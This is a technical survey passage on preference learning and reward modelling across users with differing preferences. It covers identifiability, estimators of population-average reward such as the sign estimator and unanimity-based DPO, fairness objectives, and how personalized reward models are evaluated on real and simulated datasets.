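Ideal-point models have a further unknown, which is how much each feature counts when users judge distance. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, assume that all users share a matrix M for this purpose. User u's reward for a response at position x is

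−(x − a_u)ᵀM(x − a_u),

where a_u is her ideal point. With d features, M has D = d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries and each user adds d more. For K users, this requires at least D + dK measurements, or d + D/K per user on average.

With ten features, a single user would have to supply 65 measurements, but 100 users would need to supply only about 10.6 each. Each user must supply at least ten, because other users' answers don't reveal her ideal point. The comparisons must also cover at least 66 different items (D + d + 1). Canal and colleagues construct sets of comparisons that reach these minimums.

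These counts assume that each measurement reveals exactly how much closer one item is to the user's ideal than the other. A real answer reveals only which item she prefers, and it is sometimes wrong, so 10.6 is a minimum. Sharing M should still help with real answers, and Canal and colleagues prove error bounds for noisy binary choices that show this.

### Ambiguities that do not affect predictions

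Some ambiguities remain even with unlimited comparisons from every user. The simplest concerns the names of types. For two types with shares η₁ and η₂ that give a user's answers probabilities P₁ and P₂,

η₁P₁ + η₂P₂ = η₂P₂ + η₁P₁.

Swapping the names of the types doesn't change any prediction, so "type 1" in one fit may be "type 2" in the next. Averaging the type 1 reward functions from several fits would then mix different groups. Ordering the types by some property, such as their share of users, usually solves this.

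User vectors have a similar problem if the model learns its own features. For any invertible matrix R,

w · f(A) = (R^(−T)w) · (Rf(A)),

where R^(−T) is the transpose of R's inverse. For example, we could replace the features "length" and "bluntness" with their sum and difference. A user with weights (3, 1) would then have weights (2, 1), and all her rewards would stay the same. A penalty on the squared length of w excludes most choices of R but still allows rotations.

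Transforming all users' vectors in the same way, and adjusting the features to compensate, doesn't affect predictions for existing or new users, but it can change how we interpret the vectors. Suppose three users have weights of (3, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 2). The first user is closest to the third. If we multiply the first feature by 10 and divide its weights by 10, the first user becomes closest to the second. Clusters of user vectors can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. It is safer to compare users by their predicted choices on a fixed set of pairs. The ambiguity disappears if the features are measured quantities, such as a word count.

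Ideal points can be ambiguous too. The difference between a user's rewards for two responses depends on her ideal point only through Ma_u. If M gives bluntness no weight, then

M(a_u + c) = Ma_u

for any change c in her ideal bluntness. Canal and colleagues resolve this by choosing the shortest vector that fits. The choice doesn't affect predictions, but it would be a mistake to report the resulting number as the user's preferred level of bluntness.

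### Strength of preference or consistency of choice?

A more serious ambiguity is the size of a user's rewards. Choices reveal only her true reward gaps divided by the size of her noise, and multiplying both by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. Repeating questions doesn't help, because it only estimates the choice probabilities more precisely. The ambiguity affects predictions of what she would choose if she took more care, but not predictions of her choices under the same conditions.

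Unknown differences in noise between users can also reverse which option has the higher population-average reward. Suppose one user picks A over B 88% of the time and another picks it 27% of the time. If both have noise of size 1, their reward gaps are 2 and −1, and A has the higher average reward. If the second user has noise of size 4, her gap is −4, and B has the higher average. No number of comparisons can distinguish these two cases. Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number wouldn't change the order of the averages.

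Some training methods fit a separate scale for each comparison. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explicitly avoids treating this scale as a measure of noise, because disagreement may come from an unclear task or from legitimate differences in preferences. It also finds that variation in response length can affect the fitted scale even when the strength of preference stays the same.

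Developers could ask users how strongly they prefer a response. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that discarding such ratings and keeping only the preferred item can recover a ranking more accurately. But its model assumes that, once we know which item a user prefers, her rating is independent of the size of her reward gap. A user who barely prefers A is as likely to say "strongly" as one who loves it. The ratings are therefore pure noise by assumption, which is why discarding them can help. The theorem is a reason not to average ratings uncritically, but it isn't evidence that real ratings contain no information.

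Ratings also introduce an ambiguity, since people use scales differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two users rating the same three films, one giving them 1, 4 and 7 and the other 7, 8 and 9. They agree on the order, but we can't tell whether the first user cares more or just uses more of the scale. A developer could instead estimate each user's noise from comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a correct sum against an incorrect one. The developer must then assume that all users care equally about getting these right and are equally careful on the other questions.

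### What the extra data cost

Choosing the best of three responses requires 50% more reading than choosing between two. The answer can contain at most 1.58 bits of information instead of 1, so the information per response read is about the same. A full ranking of three requires the same reading but can contain up to 2.58 bits, so it is a better choice if users can rank the two worse responses with reasonable care. When responses are long, annotators may get tired and choose less consistently, which would appear in the model as weaker preferences.

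Repeated questions take annotation time away from new prompts. Since 1,000 questions can be enough to estimate the average level of persistent disagreement, it makes sense to repeat only a small random part of the dataset. Repeats should appear at random points in a session, because if they always come last, annotators' tiredness will look like inconsistency.

Linking answers puts users' privacy at risk even if the dataset contains no names. A long series of choices about medical or political questions can reveal a lot about a person, and somebody who knows a few of her answers may be able to find the rest. But a developer doesn't need long histories to learn how preferences vary across a population. Each user could get a new random identifier after every two or three comparisons, which would preserve the links that the identification results require. A user-specific reward model needs a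 longer record, but only for users who want personalized responses.

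## Can a collective objective be learned without knowing each user?

A developer who trains one language model for everybody needs only a collective objective, which is one score per response that combines all users' rewards, and not each user's reward function. Pooled training already produces such a score, the Borda count, but it depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues found that, across 1,519 Pew survey questions, changing how often each answer is drawn for comparison could alter the Borda ranking on 306 and the top answer on 136. The population-average reward doesn't depend on sampling, so it would be useful to learn it from the same anonymous comparisons.

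### One dataset, many averages

Suppose two user types are equally common. The first picks A over B with probability 2/3 + t, and the second with probability 2/3 − t. A random user then picks A two-thirds of the time, whatever t is. Each type's reward gap is the log-odds of its choice probability, so the average gap is

½ log[(4/9 − t²) / (1/9 − t²)].

| t | First type picks A | Second type picks A | All users | Average reward gap |
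|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 86.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 96.7% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 1.41 |
| 0.33 | 99.7% | 33.7% | 66.7% | 2.51 |

As t approaches 1/3, the average grows without limit, and the anonymous data stay the same.

In this table A always has the higher average, but a small change makes the ranking ambiguous too. Suppose half of the population consists of the two types with t = 0.3, and everyone in the other half picks B two-thirds of the time. Overall, 50% of users pick A, and the average gap is ½ × 1.41 − ½ × 0.69 = 0.36 in favour of A. If we swap the names of A and B, the average favours B by 0.36 but 50% of users still pick A, so no algorithm can tell which of the two populations produced the data.

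Shirali and colleagues adapt this construction from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang and generalize it to any number of responses. They conclude that no algorithm can learn the ranking by population-average reward from anonymous comparisons. They also give a second proof that works for any continuous choice model. If everybody in a population has a reward gap of 1 in favor of A, the average gap is 1. The average is the same if 1% of users have a gap of 100 and the rest are indifferent, but then only 50.5% of users pick A. With a gap of 10,000 for one user in 10,000, the figure is 50.005%, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough to find the better response. These preferences may be unrealistically strong, but no reward gap in the first construction exceeds 3.4.

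Both proofs allow users to assign any reward to any response, so they are consistent with the earlier result that binary comparisons identify the mean weights when rewards are linear in continuously varying features.

### Correcting DPO for the variance

One way around the impossibility is to accept an approximation. Ordinary DPO ignores how much users' reward gaps vary. Shirali and colleagues add the variance term from the expansion given earlier, so that the predicted probability becomes

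σ(h) + (α/2) σ″(h) V,

where h is the reward gap implied by the language model in training and V is the variance of the gap across users. Setting α to 1 follows the theory, and setting it to 0 gives DPO back.

The variance V of users' reward gaps is difficult to estimate. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator, meaning a method that minimizes an average loss over the data, can estimate V consistently from anonymous comparisons, but pairs of answers from the same user are enough. They train a second model on such pairs to predict the probability that one user makes two given choices. To estimate V for responses A and B, we give this model the same comparison twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability that a user picks A both times, and J₂ the predicted probability that she picks A first and B second. J₁ + J₂ is the probability of picking A, so the variance of users' choice probabilities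 is J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². Dividing this by σ′(m)², where m is the average reward gap, gives approximately V.

The correction works well when users differ moderately. Suppose two equally common types have gaps of 1.5 and −0.5, so the average is 0.5. They pick A 82% and 38% of the time, and the pooled fit gives a gap of 0.40. J₁ is 0.405, so the estimated V is 0.88 instead of the true 1, and the corrected fit gives a gap of 0.50.

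The correction does badly when a minority feels strongly. In the earlier 70/30 population, with gaps of 1 and −3, the average gap is −0.2 but the pooled fit gives 0.10. The correction raises this to 0.17, which is further from the true average. Variance measures how much users disagree, but not which side feels more strongly. The correction can change the order of several responses, because it enlarges the fitted gaps most for responses that divide users.

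If no user in the dataset judged the same pair twice, the second model has to extrapolate from users' answers to different pairs. But if users did judge pairs twice, their memory of the first answer would inflate J₁.

### Learning from unanimous panels

With more information about annotators, the average can be learned exactly. Suppose there are K equally common types, and one member of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all K agree. Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the odds that a unanimous panel picked A are

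Π_u σ(z_u) / Π_u σ(−z_u) = exp(Σ_u z_u),

where z_u is type u's reward gap. The probability that a unanimous panel picked A is therefore σ(K × average gap). Training DPO on these cases with the loss −log σ(K h) recovers the policy that is best for the average reward.

If two types have gaps of 3 and −1, both pick A 25.6% of the time and both pick B 3.5% of the time. The log of the ratio of these two frequencies is 2, and dividing by K = 2 gives the correct average gap of 1.

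The panel's composition has to match the population. K users drawn at random would all pick A with probability p^K, where p is the pooled choice probability, so their unanimous verdicts contain no information about the average beyond p. For the 70/30 population, each panel could have seven majority users and three minority users. If a panel is unanimous, the log-odds that it chose A are 7 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −2, and dividing by ten gives the correct average, −0.2. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

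Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no consistent loss can use the split votes if it depends on the responses only through the trained policy and the original model. The probability that exactly the types in a group S pick A, divided by the probability that every type picks B, is exp(Σ_{u in S} z_u). For a split vote, this ratio can change when the gaps of individual types change, even if their average does not. A consistent loss must have its minimum in the same place for every set of gaps with the same average, so the split votes can't contribute to it.

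The theorem doesn't apply if the developer fits reward models first. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting one for each user type, averaging them, relabelling the comparisons with the average reward and then running DPO. This uses all the answers, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type.

Both remedies were tested in a small simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common user types. The average reward was highest for responses about ten steps to either side of a central one, but DPO favoured the central response. The variance correction with α = 1 moved the preference to the two correct regions, and α = 2 strengthened that preference. Training with the unanimity loss produced a policy close to the optimal one.

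The larger experiment tested only the unanimity loss. It used Llama-3-8B and the HH-RLHF prompts, with three simulated user types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The table shows how often each trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the true average reward.

| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One random type labels each pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
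| Unanimous labels from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The researchers redrew the three simulated votes for each pair until all three agreed, so no pair was lost. The comparison therefore leaves out the method's main drawback, which is that it discards data. Unanimous labels are also less noisy than single votes, which may account for part of the gain.

Another possible remedy is to give some training data more weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the trained model's average utility changes when one source of training data gets slightly more weight. If the weights are optimal, this effect is zero for every source, whereas in ordinary RLHF the effects only average to zero. That isn't evidence that the usual weights are good, because the effects average to zero in any weighted fit, since multiplying all the weights by the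 same number doesn't change the trained model. Choosing better weights by this criterion requires knowing the average reward, which is what the developer was trying to learn.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid collecting more data by assuming that users' rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average: for every user who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Normally distributed weights satisfy this assumption.

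Write the reward gap of a random user as t + δ, where t is the average gap between A and B and δ is her deviation from it. The probability that she picks A is

g(t) = E[σ(t + δ)].

The function g increases with t because σ does. Since δ and −δ have the same distribution, g(0) = E[σ(δ)] = E[σ(−δ)] = 1 − g(0), so g(0) = ½. A majority therefore picks A exactly when A has the higher average reward.

The proof requires δ, the deviation in the gap, to be symmetric. Aouad and colleagues state their general assumption for each response separately, which doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three equally large groups deviate from the average by 1, −1 and 0 for response A, and by −1, 0 and 1 for response B. Each response satisfies the assumption, but the deviations in the gap are 2, −1 and −1. If A's average reward is 0.1 higher than B's, only 49% of users pick A. Their version for linear rewards avoids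 the problem by assuming that the whole weight vector is symmetric.

If the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward in each pair, we only need to learn which option wins, not by how much. The sign estimator therefore replaces the cross-entropy loss with the number of comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. For each pair, this loss is lowest when the model ranks the majority's choice higher, and under symmetry the average reward ranks every pair the same way as the majority.

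In the earlier example where A has the highest average reward but divides users, the pooled fit ranks B above A if most comparisons involve C. The sign estimator ranks A first however often C appears, because A wins a majority against both B and C.

Sign estimation recovers only the order of responses or, with linear rewards, the direction of the average weight vector. For linear rewards, the missing scale hardly matters, because changing it has the same effect as changing how closely the trained model must stay to the original, which developers tune anyway. For general rewards, Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that two reward functions with the same order can lead to different policies when the trained model must stay close to the original.

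It also learns more slowly than standard methods. With n comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks like n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a typical estimator. Rotating the correct weight vector by a small angle a reverses the predicted order only for pairs that are nearly tied. The share of such pairs and the typical majority on each are both proportional to a, so the expected loss rises by about a². The random error in measuring this rise is about √(a/n). The two are equal when a is about n^(−1/3), which explains the cube root, because the effect of a smaller rotation can't be distinguished from noise. The n^(−1/3) rate is still much better than the rate for estimating the whole distribution of weights without assuming its shape, which gets worse as the number of features grows.

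The error count is also hard to minimize, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. Aouad and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training. They can't use the usual convex substitute for the error count, because that is the cross-entropy loss of the pooled fit.

### A test on simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 digital twins, which are language-model personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini used a summary of each person's answers to estimate the probability that this person would prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a vector of 2,880 feature weights to each persona, treated these 200 vectors as the true population, and simulated BTL choices from them.

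| Variation between personas | Angle, pooled fit | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, pooled fit | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Most exaggerated setting | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The angle is between the estimated and true average weight vectors, and disagreement is the share of pairs that the two vectors order differently. According to the paper's summary, the angle falls from 63° to 41° and disagreement from 12% to 8%. The summary also claims that disagreement falls by about 40%, but the figures in the first row give a 29% reduction.

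An angle of 42° is still large, and would reverse 23% of comparisons if feature differences were spread evenly in all directions. It reversed only 8%, so much of the angular error must lie along directions in which real pairs of responses hardly differ. Disagreement is therefore a more useful measure for a developer than the angle.

The researchers also compared the sign estimator with the mixture algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues, which takes into account which answers came from the same user. The mixture algorithm improved on the pooled fit with two fitted types, but did worse with three or five than with two. The sign estimator, which ignores which answers came from the same user, beat it in every case. But each simulated user judged only five pairs, which is often too few to assign her to the right type, so a mixture might do better with more answers per user.

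The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the test is some evidence that the method can work when the assumption is violated. It is weaker evidence about how the method would perform with real people. The personas are language models, their preference probabilities for the same pair typically differed by only about 10 percentage points, and their simulated choices followed the BTL formula exactly. Earlier work found that such models predict the interviewees' held-out survey answers with about 88% accuracy, but choosing between chatbot responses is a different task.

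### When the majority and the average disagree

In the 70/30 population, 52.6% of users pick the option with the lower average reward. The deviations from the average are not symmetric, because a large group is slightly above it and a small group is far below. The sign estimator follows the majority's choice, so it ranks the options in the wrong order. With only two options, it always gives the same order as the pooled fit, so it does not protect a minority with a lot at stake.

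Anonymous answers about a single pair can't show whether symmetry holds, but answers about several pairs can sometimes show that it doesn't. Under symmetry, majorities follow the average rewards, so they can't form a cycle. The majorities in the earlier 60/40 population do form one, so symmetry fails there. With uniform sampling, the sign estimator would rank the responses C, A, B, which happens to be their order by average reward. This ranking contradicts only the narrowest majority, B over C. If the developer sampled B and C together more often, the ranking would contradict a different majority instead, so when majorities form a cycle, the estimator's ranking does depend on the dataset.

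### Objectives that need the types

A developer may not want to maximize average reward, even with a perfect estimate of it, because a policy with a high average can still serve some users very badly. Chakraborty and colleagues instead look for the policy that maximizes the expected reward of the worst-off type. This max-min objective comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory. It requires each type's reward function, so developers must first fit a mixture. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine trained models with less computation, says that max-min training can be unstable and takes a lot of computation.

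Max-min has a more basic problem, which is that comparisons don't determine the zero point of a type's rewards, so "worst-off" has no meaning until somebody fixes one. Shirali and colleagues generalize this. Suppose a rule gives each response a collective score based on the types' rewards for it. If the resulting ranking must stay the same when we add a different constant to each type's rewards, the rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant. This rules out both max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies the types' rewards together.

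The proof compares two responses with reward vectors r₁ and r₂. If adding the same vector c to both never changes their ranking, the ranking can depend only on the difference r₂ − r₁. Shirali and colleagues write the difference in scores as ψ(r₂ − r₁) and show that ψ(r + s) = ψ(r) + ψ(s), so under mild conditions ψ must be linear. Strictly, invariance of the ranking determines the score only up to an increasing transformation. For example, the exponential of the average isn't affine but ranks responses the same way the average does. This doesn't affect the conclusion about rankings.

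Chidambaram and colleagues use regret, which is the reward of a type's best available option minus the reward the type actually gets. This avoids the zero-point problem because any constant added to the type's rewards cancels. Their algorithm combines the language models that EM-DPO trained for each type into one policy, chosen to minimize the largest regret of any type.

The table compares the three objectives for two equally common types and two responses.

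| Case | Type 1's rewards for A, B | Type 2's rewards for A, B | Highest average | Max-min | Min-max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | A | B | A |
| Add 5 to type 2's rewards | 3, 1 | 5, 6 | A | A | A |
| Multiply type 2's rewards by 4 | 3, 1 | 0, 4 | B | B | B |

The first two rows describe identical choices, yet max-min gives different answers for them. A developer could fix this by measuring each type's gain over a common baseline, such as a response from the original model. The constants would then cancel, but the choice of baseline would affect which type counts as worst off.

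The affine result doesn't apply to regret because regret, like the Borda count, also depends on the rewards of other responses. Both are therefore sensitive to which alternatives are included. In the original case, A causes a regret of 1 for type 2, while B causes a regret of 2 for type 1, so A is better. Adding a response C with a reward of −3 for type 1 and 4 for type 2 raises type 2's regret under A to 4 and the largest regret under B to 3. The rule then switches from A to B, even though it doesn't choose C.

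### Comparing the strength of preferences

Comparisons can't distinguish strong preferences from consistent choices, so we can't use them to determine whether the first or last row of the table is correct. This matters because the highest average and min-max regret both select A in one of these rows and B in the other.

Using the population-average reward thus means assuming that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone. Min-max regret makes the same assumption, and also treats every type as equally well served when it gets its favourite response. Raw max-min also requires comparing reward levels across types, such as whether type 1 with a reward of 3 is better off than type 2 with a reward of 5.

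Aouad and colleagues justify the average with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that individuals and society both have consistent preferences over lotteries, that society treats individuals symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever all individuals are. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities. But as Aouad and colleagues note, those utilities come from choices between lotteries. Rewards in RLHF come from noisy choices between definite responses, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two scales agree. Shirali and colleagues regard the average as the natural choice among affine rules, because other weights would treat people unequally. But they accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and they describe the choice of rule as a social question.

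Max-min and min-max regret also do not depend on how common each type is. This protects small groups but lets errors in the fitted mixture strongly affect the policy. If EM creates a type for the 2% of annotators who misread the instructions, that type can determine the policy. In an average over users, its 2% share would limit its influence unless its fitted rewards were very large.

### One policy or several?

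A personalized policy avoids most of these comparisons. If each user gets the response that her own reward function ranks highest, adding a constant to her rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which response she gets. Personalization can also raise the average reward substantially. In the earlier example with three types of summary reader, no shared summary length gives an average reward above 1.33, but giving each type its favourite length gives an average of 3.

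The case for a shared policy is partly practical, because a new or anonymous user's type is unknown, and a developer may not want to store users' answers or run several models. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore offer separate models for when the type is known and the min-max regret policy for when it isn't.

A shared policy may also be worth having even when personalization is easy. Shirali and colleagues give truth and safety as areas where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual taste. If a user prefers to hear that a vaccine is dangerous, a policy that perfectly maximized her reward would tell her that it is. Some responses, such as instructions for harming somebody, also affect people other than the user, and her comparisons may not reflect their interests. A shared policy doesn't solve this by itself, because averaging all users' preferences still leaves out people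 who aren't users.

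## How are these models tested, and how well do they predict real users?

A personalized policy can help only if the reward model behind it predicts what each user wants. Researchers have tested these predictions on simulated and real users, and the reported gains range from nothing to tens of percentage points. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the tests.

### Four claims that a test can support

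| Claim | Who must answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The method recovers the true parameters | Simulated users | Error in rewards and shares, after matching type labels |
| It predicts the choices of users it was trained on | Users with several comparisons each | Accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration on held-out comparisons |
| It predicts new users from a few answers | Users left out of training | The same measures, for each number of answers |
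| It leads to better responses | The users who receive the responses | Win rate judged by the user concerned |

Barreto and colleagues call prediction for users in the training data intra-user generalization, and prediction for anyone in the population inter-user generalization. A model that stores one vector per training user can do well at intra-user generalization and still be unable to predict a new user's preferences.

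Type labels are arbitrary, so we have to match the fitted types to the true ones before we measure how well the model recovers them. Suppose two types have true reward gaps of 2 and −1, and the fitted gaps are −0.8 and 1.9. In the order listed, the errors are 2.8 and 2.9. After we swap the labels, they are 0.1 and 0.2. With K types, we try all K! orderings and keep the one with the smallest error. If the model learns its own features, we should compare predicted reward gaps instead of user vectors.

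A model can predict users' choices well without recovering much about their individual preferences. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues gave each simulated user a known direction in the space of response embeddings. Their method predicted about 90% of these users' choices, but in a separate recovery test it matched roughly half of the users to another user's direction.

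Accuracy ignores how confident a prediction was. If 60% of users pick A, a model that gives A a probability of 60% and one that gives it 95% are both right 60% of the time. Their average log losses are 0.67 and 1.23, so the first model has the better log-likelihood. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test. If two types of user with opposite preferences are equally common, a single reward model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict any user's choices.

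### Splits, baselines and controls

A sound test holds out both users and prompts. If the same two responses appear in training and test data, a model can memorize which one usually wins without learning anything about the user. Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole prompts in their simulation. On real conversations they held out individual turns, which is less strict because another turn from the same conversation may remain in the training data.

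The most important baseline is a single reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and an existing reward model is not a substitute. With 25 comparisons from each new user, the adapted model of Eldagla and colleagues correctly predicted 66.3% of choices, compared with 63.8% for the existing model they started from. But the shared part of their model, which ignores who the user is, predicted 66.6%, so the whole gain came from fitting the population better rather than from personalization.

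The other baseline is a separate model for each user. If these separate models do as well as the user-specific reward model, sharing information between users has added nothing. They should do badly when there are few comparisons per user.

We can also shuffle the user labels and fit the model again. The shuffled model has the same number of parameters and comparisons, but each of its "users" is a random collection of answers. If it beats the single reward model by as much as the original did, the gain can't come from knowing which user gave each answer. Eldagla and colleagues ran a related check by predicting each user's choices with a direction fitted to another user. In their simulation, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On real data, the difference was about zero.

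These controls don't replace inspecting the data. The published code for LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them, and a model could pick the right answer from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They report, citing correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the bug affected the published accuracies, so LoRe's original results on new users are no longer good evidence.

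### How accurate could a perfect model be?

Nobody can predict all of a user's choices if she sometimes contradicts herself. Suppose we ask a user many questions twice, and she gives the same answer 82% of the time. If she picks her favourite with the same probability p on every pair, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82,

so p = 0.9. A perfect model would predict 90% of her choices. This is higher than 82% because a prediction only fails when one noisy answer goes the wrong way, whereas a repeat compares two noisy answers.

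But she might instead be certain about 64% of the pairs and toss a coin on the other 36%. She would still repeat 0.64 + 0.18 = 82% of her answers, and now a perfect model would be right only 82% of the time. In general, let m be the difference between the probabilities of her two possible answers on a pair. The repeat rate is c = (1 + E[m²])/2 and the ceiling is (1 + E[m])/2. Since m lies between 0 and 1, E[m] lies between E[m²] and its square root, and so

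c ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2c − 1))/2.

Personalization can improve on the best single reward model's performance by at most the gap between that performance and this ceiling. Suppose 80% of users are of one type and 20% of another. The two types agree on half of all pairs and have opposite preferences on the rest, and every user picks the option she prefers 90% of the time.

| Users | Best single model | Perfect personalized model |
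|---|---|---|
| Majority type | 90% | 90% |
| Minority type | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 82% | 90% |

The largest possible gain in average accuracy here is 8 points, all of it from the minority, whose accuracy rises by 40 points. Tests should therefore report accuracy for the worst-served group as well as the average.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this distance the room for personalization. They suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, but they base this on a survey questionnaire convention for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, and not on how often people make the same choice when a comparison is repeated. They list the consistency as unknown for their one dataset with human annotators.

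### When a good overall fit hides the groups

A single reward model can closely match the pooled choices of all users and still predict each group's choices poorly. *Position*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that reporting only the overall fit conceals this. It simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits one BTL model to their pooled comparisons. The fitted weights are close to zero. The mean squared error is 0.008 for the pooled predictions and 0.06 to 0.07 within each group, about eight times as large.

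If these are errors in choice probabilities, a squared error of 0.0625 means that predictions for a group member are typically off by about 25 percentage points. A model that always predicts 50% has this error when each group picks its favourite 75% of the time.

The paper's second simulation varies how different the groups are. The ratio of within-group error to pooled error rises from 1.08 to 4.32. I would not use this ratio on its own, because it also grows when the pooled fit improves. With exactly opposite groups and unlimited data, the pooled error would approach zero and the ratio would grow without limit, even though the predictions for individuals had hardly changed.

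The paper also claims that when groups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot identify the groups and their preferences "regardless of sample size". This is true if preferences can take any form, or if the groups are equal in size and have exactly opposite preferences. But two BTL types are generically identifiable from comparisons among five or more responses, so the claim isn't true of conflicting preferences in general. The simulations don't confirm it either, because a single model would make errors within the groups even where a mixture model could recover both groups.

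The paper's proposals do not depend on this claim. It asks researchers to disclose four things:

- **Composition.** Which groups supplied the comparisons, and in what proportions.
- **Results within groups.** The posterior distribution for each group's preferences, and not just for the pooled ones.
- **The identification gap.** How much the data leave undetermined.
- **Sensitivity to the prior.** How far the conclusions change with the assumed mixture.

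For anonymous comparisons, the most informative check is how much the results change with the prior. A population divided between opposite types can produce the same choices as one that is mostly indifferent. The prior then determines which of these populations a Bayesian model favors, however many comparisons it is given, and the model's output may look equally precise either way.

### The datasets

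Most tests on human users rely on a few public datasets. Simulated datasets are larger and give full control over who disagrees with whom.

| Dataset | Who answers | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Median 22 for 723 selected users |
| Chatbot Arena | 13,383 visitors to a public website | Median 7 for 131 selected users |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 15,000 people in five countries | Median 225 for 200 selected users |
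| TL;DR | Paid annotators comparing summaries | Many, from the five most active annotators |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users built from reward models | As many as the researcher wants |
| Personalized RewardBench (2026) | A language model following users' criteria | One |

The figures for PRISM and Chatbot Arena come from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), which combined selected data from both into a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench. We know less about each PRISM user than the number of comparisons implies, because participants rated several responses in each turn and the researchers turned every pair of ratings into a comparison. Four ratings therefore give six comparisons. The median user had only five conversations. PRISM also focuses on values and controversial topics, which makes it unlike everyday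 chatbot use.

Eldagla and colleagues chose 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 comparisons. This is far more data per person than PRISM offers, but people who complete that many comparisons may not be typical.

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets, including P-SOUPS, whose simulated users have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. They call a pair of responses highly controversial if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority.

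| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Highly controversial pairs | Agreement with the majority, by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

These rates mix persistent disagreement with inconsistency. For example, suppose five annotators with identical tastes judged every pair, all agreeing on half of them and each tossing a coin on the rest. They would disagree on 47% of pairs, 31% would be highly controversial, and each annotator would agree with the majority 84% of the time. These figures are very close to the TL;DR row. The TL;DR annotators may still have different tastes, but their disagreement gives little reason to expect personalization to work. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so all their disagreement is persistent.

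### How simulated users make the task easier

Simulated users usually disagree with each other more often than real people do, and their choices are perfectly consistent. If two equally common types of user have opposite preferences on every pair, a single reward model can't exceed 50% accuracy, while a model that knows each user's type reaches 100%. Suppose instead that users pick their favourite only 70% of the time and that the types disagree on only a fifth of the pairs. Knowing the type then raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on that fifth, so the average gain across all pairs is 4 points instead of 50. In practice the gain would be even smaller, because the model has to infer the type from a few noisy answers.

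The simulation may also match the method's assumptions. PersonalLLM creates new users by mixing the scores of eight reward models, and LoRe, PAL's prototypes and VRF all represent a user as a mixture of a few shared elements. Even before training, these models therefore have roughly the right form for PersonalLLM's simulated users. Nobody knows whether that form also fits real people.

Simulated tests can also be too easy if a language model writes a response for each persona and that persona always prefers its own response, because a single reward function can then succeed by recognizing which response belongs to which persona. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by having all 60 simulated users judge the same pool of responses. But they also discarded pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent, so the true reward directions predicted every choice correctly, which could not happen with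 people.

Simulations are still useful for testing whether a method can work at all. If it fails to recover preferences that researchers built into the simulated data, we can infer little about real users from a null result on their data.

### Results with simulated users

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the three datasets above, using Llama-2-7B for the reward models. When users strongly disagreed, the best and worst methods differed by up to 36%. The most accurate method, personalized reward modelling, adds a learned user embedding to the input and trains on a weighted sum of a user-specific loss and a loss that ignores the user. It beat the second-best method, a separate model for each user, by up to 6%. It is unsurprising that separate models did well, because the datasets have at most eight users and tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than real users supply.

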